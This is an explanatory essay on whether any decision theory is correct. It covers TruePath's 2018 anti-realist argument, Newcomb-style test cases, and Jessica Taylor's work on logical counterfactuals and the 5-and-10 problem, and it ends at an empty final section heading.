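# The claim that no decision theory is the correct one, and Jessica Taylor's reply to it

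## The question, and who argued what in 2018

Anti-realism about decision theory is the view that no decision theory is the correct one. A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and picks an option. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several such rules, which agree about nearly every ordinary choice but disagree about a few peculiar ones. Much of the literature is about which rule is right in those cases. The anti-realist replies that "right" has no settled meaning here. One theory can be better than another by some stated test, but different theories do best on different tests.

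On 10 October 2018, the pseudonymous writer TruePath posted *Decision Theory Anti-realism* on LessWrong, the web forum of a community with a long-standing interest in reasoning and AI. The post, copied from his own blog, whose theme he gave as "rejecting rationality realism", argues that no decision theory is the correct one. He wrote that people can argue about the best decision theory much as they argue about the best programming language. He thought they were wrong to treat the question like one about the chemical structure of benzene, where there is a fact to find.

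Jessica Taylor criticized TruePath's thesis in the comments, using his own chemical comparison against him. Taylor is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, and decision theory is first on the list of subjects she works on. The thesis is easy to attribute to Taylor because in 2020 she wrote about a related view she had once held, counterfactual nonrealism, according to which there is no fact about what would have happened had an agent acted otherwise. That view is about the counterfactuals that many decision theories use, while TruePath's thesis is about how to rank the theories themselves.

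### What the theories have in common

Decision theory has a normative branch, about what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose, and a descriptive branch, about how people actually choose. The *Decision Theory FAQ* that crazy88 co-wrote in 2013 adds a prescriptive branch, about how people can choose better given their limits. The 2018 dispute belongs mainly to the normative branch.

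The usual way to set up a problem is to list the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. In the FAQ's example, it costs $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire. An owner who insures ends up with $99,900 in house or cash whether or not the house burns. An owner who does not insure has $100,000 if the house doesn't burn and nothing if it does. To compare the acts, the owner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each act. Counting only money, insurance is worth buying when the chance of fire is above one in a thousand.

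Money is a poor measure of what people want, so decision theorists use utilities, numbers that reflect how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. For someone with no savings, a million dollars might have a utility of 1,000 and three million only 1,500. That person does better to take a sure million than an even chance of three million or nothing, because the gamble's expected utility is only 750, even though it pays more on average.

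The rival theories can all accept this arithmetic, but they differ over which probabilities to use. In the insurance case they agree that the chance of fire is the same whether or not you buy a policy, because buying a policy doesn't cause fires and, fraud and carelessness aside, isn't evidence that a fire is coming.

In a second example from crazy88 and a co-author, someone is thinking of stealing a coat. If the police are going to bring a charge, it is better to be in jail with a coat than without one, and if they are not, it is better to be free with a coat than without one. Decision theorists say that stealing *dominates* because it is better in either state. The argument for stealing is plainly bad, because stealing makes the charge more likely. Dominance is uncontroversial only when the state of the world is independent of the act, and the theories disagree when the two are independent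 in one sense but not in another.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether the agent takes one box or both. The contents of the closed box are already fixed when the agent chooses.

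| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. Nothing the agent does now can put money into the box or take it out. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. The closed box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. This is the dominance argument again, and defenders of CDT consider it sound here because the act, unlike the theft of the coat, does not influence the state.

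**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the best expected outcome given that the agent chooses it. If the agent learns that it has taken only the closed box, the million is very probably in it, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learns that it has taken both boxes, the million is very probably not there, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

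**Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, has the agent choose a policy rather than individual acts. A policy is a function from everything the agent might observe to what it then does. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account, and then follows it. In advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $11,000, so UDT also recommends taking one box.

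**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends taking one box. If the predictor succeeds by working out what the agent's decision algorithm will do, the algorithm's output affects both the forecast and the act, and FDT tells the agent to choose as if it were setting the output in both. Some academic philosophers are unpersuaded. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz then published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, explaining why FDT has trouble persuading philosophers and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

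EDT, UDT and FDT all take one box here, and only CDT takes both. The three disagree in a variant where the closed box is made of glass, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing it full, and the agent sees the million inside. EDT now takes both boxes, since the agent already knows what is in them and $1,001,000 is better news than $1,000,000. CDT also takes both. UDT and FDT leave the extra $1,000, because agents who would take it seldom find the box full. A reader who was sure that EDT had the right answer in the first version may be less sure in the second, or may decide that UDT and FDT are wrong to leave the $1,000.

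### Realism and anti-realism

Realism about decision theory is the view that some decision theory is correct, regardless of anyone's purpose in asking. Suppose two people face Newcomb's problem with the same beliefs and the same desire for money, and one concludes that she should take one box while the other concludes that she should take both. A realist would say that at least one of them has reasoned badly. Anti-realism is the view that no decision theory is correct in this sense, and that theories are only better or worse by a stated test.

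A realist thinks there is a fact about what an agent has most reason to do with the information it has, and that the correct theory captures it. A choice can therefore be irrational even if it turns out well. In an example the FAQ borrows from a decision theory textbook, King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own in 1700, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. The attack was irrational because Carl had no good reason to expect to win.

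TruePath grants that there is a natural way to rank the theories, by how good the outcomes of their choices are for the agent. Everyday cases, such as the insurance one, don't require an exact account of what that means, but Newcomb's problem does. He lists eight exact readings, of which one favours CDT and another EDT. Once a reading is chosen, it determines which theory is best, and he thinks that without one there is no question to answer. He calls this a strong prima facie case against realism but says he has not proved realism impossible.

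TruePath thinks there is no correct decision theory to discover, so a better argument for one theory or another could not resolve his doubt. It could resolve the doubt of many people who have read the arguments for taking one box and for taking two and cannot decide between them, since they may well think that a correct theory exists and that nobody has yet shown which it is.

TruePath claims that even for one agent facing one pair of boxes and the same predictor, the question of which theory is better has no answer until someone says what "better" means. This goes further than saying that different theories suit different agents, which may be true and which a realist can accept. An agent with little memory and no time may do best with a crude rule of thumb, and the correct theory, whatever it is, might itself approve of the agent's using one.

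TruePath compared decision theories to models of computation. Nobody asks whether the Turing machine or the register machine is the *true* model, he argued. Both are legitimate formal constructs, and people use whichever fits the question. A commenter objected that computer scientists also prove which models are equivalent and which are more powerful. The commenter expected decision theories to fall into a similar partial order, with some "just straight up better than others" for anyone with the power to implement them. Another commenter, who sided with TruePath, replied that "better" was the word in dispute and needed a criterion.

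The objection has some force, but less than it first seems to. Models of computation can be ranked because people agree to measure their power by which functions they can compute. Decision theory has no measure that is as widely accepted, and TruePath complains that people argue as if it did. But a theory that did better than its rivals on every test anyone cared about would not need an agreed measure. If TruePath is right about the two readings that divide CDT and EDT, neither of them beats the other on every test, but this does not show that no theory could.

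Few people on LessWrong would say that a True Decision Theory exists, so he may seem to have had no opponents. The commenter who took his side thought that their arguments implied that they believed in one. The commenter's example was the debate over whether evidential decision theory gives people a reason to cooperate with agents in other parts of a multiverse, which seemed to be about an independent fact of rationality and to have no engineering purpose. Ben Garfinkel made a similar observation at length in *Realism and Rationality* (2019), where he wrote that members of the community often call themselves anti-realists about normative questions, which seems to be in tension with some of what they work on. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion, that giving up realism may mean losing more than people recognise.

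### The argument's setting

TruePath presented the October post as a return to his blog's usual theme. He wrote that a recent flurry of posts in the community about which decision theory to prefer had prompted it.

A broader debate was under way at the same time. In September, Richard Ngo (2018) described a mindset in *Realism about rationality* that he thought was common in the community but did not share. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence to turn out to be like momentum rather than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write down exact equations for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on more or less everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo listed several ideas that realism makes seem natural, including the idea that there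 is an "ideal" decision theory and others about morality, probability and the form that advanced AI will take. He added that he was not calling all of them false.

Ngo and TruePath both use the word "realism" and both doubt that there is an ideal decision theory, but for different reasons. Ngo doubts that neat mathematics will fit something as messy as intelligence. By 2020 he preferred to put this as a doubt about the limit, saying that "more intelligent" may make good sense while "perfectly rational" does not. TruePath objects that the two readings of "better" pick different winners, and they would still do so however exact CDT and EDT were, and even if intelligence were as tractable as momentum. Ngo's doubt could also hold without TruePath's, since there might be one privileged test of a good decision, and the behaviour that passes it might be far too complicated for any simple theory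 to describe.

People also disagreed about how much either doubt mattered. In a comment on Ngo's post, one researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents, and the kind of work Ngo was sceptical of) wrote that there was no true decision theory "out there in the world". The researcher planned to continue the work anyway, because something about decisions and agency was still confusing even after granting this, and AI safety looked fairly hopeless while the confusion lasted.

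## How to compare two decision theories, and why the result depends on the test

TruePath started from a standard that ranks decision theories by how well their choices turn out for the agent. Applying it requires comparing what happens when an agent follows one theory with what happens when it follows another. But a physical agent facing a single choice does only one thing, and (quantum randomness aside) its makeup and the laws of physics determine what it does. So the comparison has to be about what would happen if something were different. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes several changes one could imagine, and the ranking of the theories depends on which change one picks.

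TruePath used an invented theory, Floating Decision Theory, to show that our intuitions about choice can fail. The theory agrees with CDT except when you have fallen off the Empire State Building and are passing the fifth floor, where it recommends floating gently to the ground. A naive comparison of outcomes ranks it above CDT because floating is far better than falling, even though you can't choose to float. TruePath thought Newcomb's problem had a similar defect. In that problem, we are supposed to treat both choices as open, even though the predictor can succeed only because the agent's makeup already settles what the agent will do.

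A commenter objected that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent actually faces. You should float if you suddenly remember that you're wearing flying boots, and a theory isn't flawed because this never happens. The objection seems right. Also, the falling person hits the ground whatever she decides, whereas someone in Newcomb's problem who decided to take one box would succeed. If that person's makeup rules out deciding otherwise, the same is true of a homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance. So the falling example doesn't show that Newcomb's problem offers no real choice. But TruePath only needs to show that "what would happen if she took one box" has more than one meaning.

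There is good reason to think the result depends on the test. Schwarz describes the intuitions that a choice you didn't make would not have broken any law of nature and would not have required the universe to start out differently. In a deterministic world these seem incompatible, because for you to have chosen differently, either the past must have been different, perhaps including whatever the predictor saw, or a law must be broken at the moment of choice.

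### The eight tests

Let X and Y be two decision theories. TruePath listed eight things that "X is better than Y" could mean:

1. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, the agent would do better acting as X recommends than acting as Y recommends.
2. Actual agents who more often choose what X recommends do better than actual agents who more often choose what Y recommends.
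3. Actual agents who adopt or apply X do better than actual agents who adopt or apply Y.
4. If a miracle intervened earlier, when the agent acquired its programming, the agent would do better if its resulting behaviour agreed with X than if it agreed with Y.
5. If the same early miracle made the agent apply one of the theories, and not merely behave in agreement with it, the agent would do better with X.
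6. Agents whose programming inclines them to adopt X when they consider the matter do better than agents inclined to adopt Y.
7. Programmers who write agents to reason in a way that favours X's choice produce agents that do better than those of programmers who favour Y's choice.
8. Programmers who are themselves inclined to accept or apply X produce agents that do better than those of programmers inclined towards Y.

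He said his list was incomplete, and one commenter thought it missed a bigger problem, the word "outcomes". Suppose you buy a used sedan for $10,000, pay $5 to swap it for a motorcycle, pay another $5 to swap that for a sports car, and sell the car for $9,995. Losing $15 this way looks irrational unless we also count your enjoyment of driving three vehicles. Agents can also care about how they decide, such as how risky or complicated their procedure is. If so, two agents who agreed on a test could still get different rankings from it.

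### Newcomb's problem under different tests

Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and suppose that it works by examining the agent's programming. A miracle can then make the agent act against its programming after the predictor has filled or not filled the closed box. That gives four average payoffs:

| | Takes the closed box alone | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed to take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
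| Programmed to take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The first test compares payoffs within a row. The miracle changes the act but not the contents of the box, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either row, and CDT does better than EDT.

The second test involves no miracles and compares what actual agents get when they do what their programming leads them to do. Agents who follow EDT take one box and get $990,000, while agents who follow CDT take both and get $11,000, so EDT does better by $979,000.

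The fourth test gives the same two figures, because the miracle changes the agent's programming and the agent then acts on the new programming. This assumes that the predictor examines the agent after the miracle. If it made its forecast earlier and didn't foresee the miracle, the contents of the box are again fixed before the miracle, and taking both boxes is again worth an extra $1,000.

People who take one box do better on average even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability *r*, people who take one box average *r* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box pays more when 2*r* × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, or when *r* is above 0.5005. This is the 50.05% at which EDT switches to one box. The first test favours two boxes however reliable the predictor is.

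The second and fourth tests agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion, another standard case, which *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) takes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the two go together only because one medical condition tends to cause both. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the condition, that everyone with it gets cancer, that cancer lowers utility by 100 units and that smoking raises it by 1. Smokers average −79 and non-smokers −20, so the second test favours not smoking. The first and fourth tests favour smoking by 1 unit, because neither a miracle at the moment of choice nor one that changed Susan's decision theory would affect whether she has the condition.

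Tests of which theory an agent *uses* can give different results from tests of what it *does*. Suppose the predictor also fines anyone who reasons by EDT $1,000,000. In Newcomb's problem, the average for EDT's users then falls from $990,000 to −$10,000, below the $11,000 average for CDT's users. Any fine above $979,000 would reverse the ranking on the third and fifth tests. An agent that takes one box out of habit pays no fine and still averages $990,000, so one-boxing can remain ahead on the second test if few one-boxers use EDT. Schwarz made a related point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that if someone were out to punish agents that use FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build one.

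### Whether EDT passes the second test by definition

An agent that uses EDT can do worse than another agent on the second test, so TruePath was not quite right to write that doing better on it is essentially the definition of EDT. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a glass box, an agent that uses EDT averages $11,000 because it seldom finds the box full, while an agent that would leave the extra $1,000 averages about $990,000. Greene observes that users of CDT and of EDT both tend to end up poor in a world of glass boxes.

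TruePath could reply that we should compare only agents who have the same evidence. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, so EDT is ahead again. The reply is fair, because EDT uses the probability of an outcome given everything the agent knows. A population average matches that probability only if everyone in the population knows the same things. Susan may know more about herself than is included in the figures for smokers. If the condition leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and she has already noticed the craving, then smoking is no further evidence about her health. According to EDT, she should then smoke, even though smokers as a group are still much sicker than non-smokers. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, and they dispute whether it always works.

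So the second test is unclear until someone says whom to average over, and only one choice makes EDT better by definition. This undermines TruePath's neatest example but supports his broader case, because "better" has even more readings than he listed.

### An ambiguous word or a missing fact

There may still be a fact about which theory is correct, even though the result depends on the test. Canada is bigger than India by area and smaller by population. The word "bigger" is ambiguous, but the countries' areas and populations are still matters of fact. Likewise, each of the eight tests has a result once someone describes the agents and the problems they face.

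TruePath would accept most of this. He thinks that once we have made the question exact, there is nothing left to argue about. A realist thinks we can still ask what the agent has most reason to do, and many realists never thought this was the same as what leaves the agent best off. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better for you. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since the blackmail has already happened, but he grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Someone with his view can accept all eight of TruePath's results as facts about when following a theory is beneficial, but deny that any of them shows which choice is rational.

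The argument is therefore strongest against people who defend a theory because it wins. Against anyone else, TruePath must also claim that no question is left over, and he supports this mainly by appealing to the burden of proof. He allows that someone might yet discover an exact criterion implicit in how every competent speaker of English talks about good decisions. He compares this to the argument that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge, which showed that the ordinary concept was more demanding than it had seemed. He thinks such a discovery would be about our language and would tell us nothing significant about the world. This doesn't adequately answer a realist, who claims that there are facts about reasons but need not claim that they are facts about English. Still, it is fair to ask the realist how anyone could discover those facts.

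### Success as the privileged test

Greene treats decision theory as an experimental subject and proposes comparing theories by running the right thought experiment. Just as a pharmacologist varies the drug and records how the patients do, a decision theorist can vary either the agent's act or the theory the agent uses, and record how well the agent does by its own values.

He borrows the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied coordination games. In one, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. The usual theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Real people mostly say heads, and win more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is the rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

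Greene's experiments give three different results in Newcomb's problem. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes does better, whether the closed box is opaque or glass. If we instead hold fixed only what the act provides no evidence about, we get EDT's advice, which is to take one box when the closed box is opaque and both when it is glass. If we vary the theory, theories that recommend one box do better in both versions. This is close to what TruePath found, and Greene agrees that the dispute is largely over what to vary.

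Unlike TruePath, Greene thinks one of these experiments tells us which decisions are rational. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. So we should give everyone the same goals and remove differences in belief, ability and luck. The people who then tend to do best are the most rational, and we have to vary the theory people use to find out who they are. Greene also excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes agents for the theory they use, such as the fine on EDT. Counting the fine against EDT would be like judging a flu drug worse than a placebo after someone had poisoned all the patients who took the drug. Newcomb's problem is a legitimate test because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

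This is a reasonable way to choose among the tests, but it probably won't persuade anyone who favours CDT. Greene himself says that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer. His result also depends on starting the experiment when the agent is first able to adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, adopting a theory can't affect the forecast, and the argument for taking one box no longer applies. Greene responds that such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

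He regards FDT as a new form of success-first theory, and some of its supporters at MIRI have adopted the label. They argue that CDT does better than EDT in some cases and worse in others, while UDT does better than both, to the extent that any theory can. Greene is more cautious and suspects that no theory does best in every legitimate experiment.

That would still allow the partial order that one of TruePath's commenters expected, in which some theories are definitely better than others and some pairs have no ranking. Suppose that X ranks above Y if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This order can rule out foolish theories without ranking the serious ones against each other. In Newcomb's problem, a rule that copied CDT but burned $100 first would rank below CDT. UDT would not rank above CDT, though, because it gives up $1,000 on the first test. Dropping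 that test would put UDT above CDT, but defenders of CDT care about that test most.

### Why success may not settle the matter

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher, argued that people haven't agreed on how to measure the performance of CDT and EDT, even on a single problem. He thought agreeing on a measure would probably be as hard as agreeing on a theory, since it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a theory that does well on it.

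The result can depend on the test even when the payoffs are clear. Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. The two will almost certainly choose alike, and pairs who both stay silent serve less time than pairs who both confess. But whatever the clone does, a prisoner who confesses serves less time than she would by staying silent, because she gets five years instead of ten, or none instead of one. Even if we ran the experiment with real people and agreed on every sentence served, we would still disagree about which comparison measures performance.

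Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend the argument from theories of choice to standards of rationality in general. One popular standard is to avoid any strategy that is certain to leave you worse off than another. They accept it but point out that very different beliefs and ways of deciding can satisfy it. Another is to use methods whose results approach the best possible over a long run of trials. This is little help with a decision about advanced AI that people may get to make only once. A third is to do what has worked before, which is sensible only if the same causes still operate. For example, gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters and a bad one to the stock market, but knowing this requires some prior view of how each works.

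Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Some readers of *Winning isn't enough* wondered who held the view it argued against, and one said he knew of nobody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies was enough to tell us what to do. In decision theory, at least, such people are easy to find, since some argue for one-boxing on the ground that one-boxers get more money. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't think their conclusion requires realism. They write that in some sense "anything goes" is probably true, but that we can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics.

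### Several standards and one right answer

A realist could also accept that no single standard covers every case. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, argues that no single quantity always determines whether a choice is rational. He is convinced that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he rejects EDT. He rejects CDT because of a case he calls the Frustrater, in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has already put a total of $100 in the boxes. If it expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

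CDT's expected values for the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope, which holds $40. Yet anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. Spencer thinks a rational agent takes the envelope.

His explanation is that CDT's measure can't guide the agent here. As soon as she settles on box A, she has reason to think the money is in box B, and vice versa. He proposes that the best measure able to guide the agent determines which choice is rational. Usually this is CDT's measure. When it isn't, he moves step by step towards EDT, holding less of the recent past fixed each time, until some option still looks best after the agent has chosen it. In the Frustrater, this happens once the prediction is no longer held fixed, and the agent takes the envelope.

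To say which measure is best, Spencer has to score them, and he runs into Oesterheld's difficulty. He scores a measure by the value the agent expects from the options it picks out, using her present probabilities for everything her choice can't affect. CDT values options the same way, so EDT's measure could not have scored higher than CDT's. In a simulation of 15,000 random problems, it scored about 96% as high. Spencer challenges EDT's supporters to find a plausible alternative way of scoring measures, and says he hasn't found one himself.

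Spencer is a pluralist about what makes choices rational, but he is still a realist who holds that in every decision problem there is a determinate fact about which options are rationally permissible. He thinks it is rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes whatever anyone's purpose in asking, which TruePath denies. Spencer's several standards could even be rewritten as one, since he notes that we could define an artificial quantity that equals 1 for every permissible option and 0 for every other, and a rational agent would always maximise it. His only objection is that this quantity wouldn't explain why the options were permissible.

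Spencer assumes that these facts exist, and he credits the philosopher Briggs with the most sustained argument that they don't. Briggs proposed two principles that any adequate decision theory must satisfy, and proved that no theory can satisfy both. Spencer replies that both principles are false.

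## How to say what would have happened: Jessica Taylor's answer

TruePath had likened choosing a decision theory to choosing a programming language or a model of computation. In a comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Taylor did not address his eight tests but suggested that the choice is more like choosing a theory of materials before modern chemistry. People then had the classical elements, alchemy, and the know-how of metalworkers, distillers and cooks. Each was useful for something, and it might have seemed that no account of materials was best. Then chemists discovered chemical elements and molecules, and their account was far more accurate and useful than any earlier one.

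She conceded that there is still no single best way to think about every material. But she thought decision theory had already produced discoveries like those of chemistry, such as probability theory, expected utility theory and Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). She answered "hell yes" to the question of whether to expect more, because the field was still so confused and had recently made so much progress. Her examples included UDT, logical inductors (which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them) and a version of EDT that she had devised.

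The commenter who had sided with TruePath replied that the comparison works only if decision theorists want to build useful agents or make good predictions, as chemists want to make useful materials. Decision theorists would then ask which theory to build into an agent for a given goal, but the commenter thought that most debates, such as the one about cooperation across a multiverse, are not framed that way. Another commenter said that chemists never settled what matter ultimately is and left that question to physicists.

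The rejoinder is right that the comparison proves little. Taylor measured chemistry's success by accuracy and usefulness, and an anti-realist can agree that some future decision theory will be far more useful than today's. Taylor denied only that having several theories now is a good reason to expect that we always will. She did not claim that CDT, EDT or UDT is correct, or that any facts about rationality hold whatever our purposes. Her doubt about whether we will always have several theories still matters to TruePath's case, because he relied on "what would happen if the agent chose otherwise" having several meanings. A better account of choice might show that some of those meanings are confused, and Taylor has tried to provide such an account.

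### The robot that reads its own code

Suppose a robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It thinks it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A outputs X. If the robot still says that it could have taken Y, it has to imagine a world in which A outputs Y. But A's output is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8. Anyone who knows that A outputs X can derive a contradiction from the assumption that it outputs Y, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

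Researchers call such an imagined world a logical counterfactual. It requires mathematics to be different, not just a suspension of the laws of physics like TruePath's miracles. FDT seems to rely on logical counterfactuals, because an agent using it considers what would follow if its own algorithm had a different output. In April 2020, Taylor used the robot to argue that nobody has a good account of logical counterfactuals and that in a sense nobody could. She also described two ways to do without them.

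One is counterfactual nonrealism, which she had held until shortly before. On this view there are only the agent's actions and observations, and no fact about what would have happened otherwise. The agent can still choose, because it doesn't know what it will do until it decides. It works out what follows from "I take X" and from "I take Y", and picks the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. It uses *material conditionals*, which claim less than an ordinary "would". "If I take Y, I get $10" is false only if the agent takes Y and doesn't get $10. So once the agent knows that it took X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is true, including both "if I take Y, I get $10" and "if I take Y, I get nothing".

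Taylor thought the main problem with this was relativism. Suppose an observer with a faster computer has already worked out that the robot will take X. The robot can still compare X with Y, but the observer can't, because every statement of the form "if the robot takes Y, then..." is trivially true for the observer. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. A commenter replied that this does no harm, since whoever knows more is more right. But in this example, the observer's extra knowledge is what stops it from saying anything useful about Y.

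Someone who accepts counterfactual nonrealism doesn't have to be an anti-realist about decision theory. She might think comparing guaranteed results is the one correct way to decide. But she can't rank theories by how the same agent would have done if it had chosen differently, and several of TruePath's tests require that.

### The choice between $5 and $10

Material conditionals can also mislead an agent while it is still deciding. Suppose an agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." Suppose that if the agent can prove this statement, it will act on it by taking the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the first because the agent would get $5 and the second because it would not take the $10. The agent can follow this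 reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever an agent can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So the agent proves the statement and takes the $5.

The proof has no false step, but the agent still gets $5 less by acting on it. One remedy is a rule that makes the agent do the opposite as soon as it proves what it will do. Taylor thought nonrealists probably need such a rule, but conceded that it has difficulties in another problem, Troll Bridge, where a troll punishes agents who cross a bridge for a stupid reason.

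*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* treats the $5 problem as a narrow bug, caused by people using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one so that they can keep using proofs. But EDT has a similar problem without any proofs, as Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) explains. If an EDT agent is certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so the expected value given that action is undefined. If the agent's procedure happens to assign it a low number, the agent takes the $5, and its certainty turns out to be accurate. A CDT agent does take the $10, but to evaluate taking the $5 it imagines a law of physics being broken, which might have other important effects.

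Taylor noticed that EDT's problem disappears if the agent assigns any nonzero probability to taking the $10. Even if that probability is one in a billion, the expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10 is exactly $10. She therefore defined an imaginary device, a conditional oracle, which outputs which of two conditional probabilities is higher, such as the chance of winning given one action and the chance given another. The events can themselves depend on programs that use the oracle. She required the oracle's answers to be the limit of cases in which every possible set of answers has nonzero probability. She proved that this requirement can always be met for a finite set of programs, and that EDT with such an oracle always takes the $10. She later noted that her extension to three or more options sometimes fails.

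She mentioned this version of EDT to TruePath. It supports her expectation of progress, because what seemed to be a reason to reject EDT was a reason to define it more carefully. But this version doesn't help anyone choose between EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem, where the two disagree even if every option has a nonzero probability.

### Different choices, different source code

Taylor's other way to avoid logical counterfactuals is to say that a robot that had acted otherwise would have had different source code. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on learning that its code was A, its code would not have been A, so the robot would not have learned that it was. The robot's question therefore rests on a mistake, and the robot doesn't need to imagine that mathematics is different.

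The drawback is that what the robot sees early on can depend on what it would do later, which makes problems harder to analyse. Taylor hoped the benefit would be that what would have happened no longer depends on who is asking. The proposal also blocks the bad argument for taking the $5. That argument relies on the fact that program A takes the $5, but a robot considering taking the $10 supposes that it is running some other program.

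Taylor also liked that this approach leads naturally to UDT. Nonrealism leads more naturally to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, which lets the agent take account of what it has seen before it chooses. This can make an agent abandon a policy it would have chosen in advance. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, you should keep your $100 under timeless decision theory but pay under UDT.

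Taylor conceded that it is often unclear what the other program would be. A commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this situation, and she accepted this as one way to specify the program. She thought the choice of program makes no difference in most problems. Where it does, TruePath's difficulty remains, because the advice still depends on which change we imagine.

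Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that the imagined worlds might be very unlike ours. If the robot's code had been different, its programmers must have written something different, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor agreed, and said the differences would eventually go back to things like random events, the universe's initial conditions or the laws of physics. Demski doubted that thinking about such worlds leads to good decisions. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between $10 on the left and $5 on the right, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that does so despite all this experience. Perhaps such agents are found mostly in strange worlds where going right pays $100. The real agent would then go right, and get $5.

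Demski thought this could keep happening. Suppose some agents have a built-in exception that makes them go right whenever they have done so on a tenth or less of their turns. If some of these agents live in worlds with very high rewards, the real agent might copy them each time its own share of right turns fell that low, and so never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. He admitted that he was playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

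Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger. If an agent that seems to want money goes right, either going right gets it the most money, or it wants something else, or it isn't maximising anything. Logical counterfactuals require the first explanation, which is the hardest to believe when left obviously pays more. She compared the case to the smoking lesion, because an odd choice is evidence about the process that produced the agent. She expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. After this exchange, Demski found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given.

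Demski's objection seems to me to lack a substantive answer. Even if logical counterfactuals are stranger, that doesn't explain why an agent facing two bills in this world should care about rewards in a world with different programmers.

Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought. One of her worries was that it needs a collection of deterministic universes, while nonrealism needs only one.

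### Choices as resources

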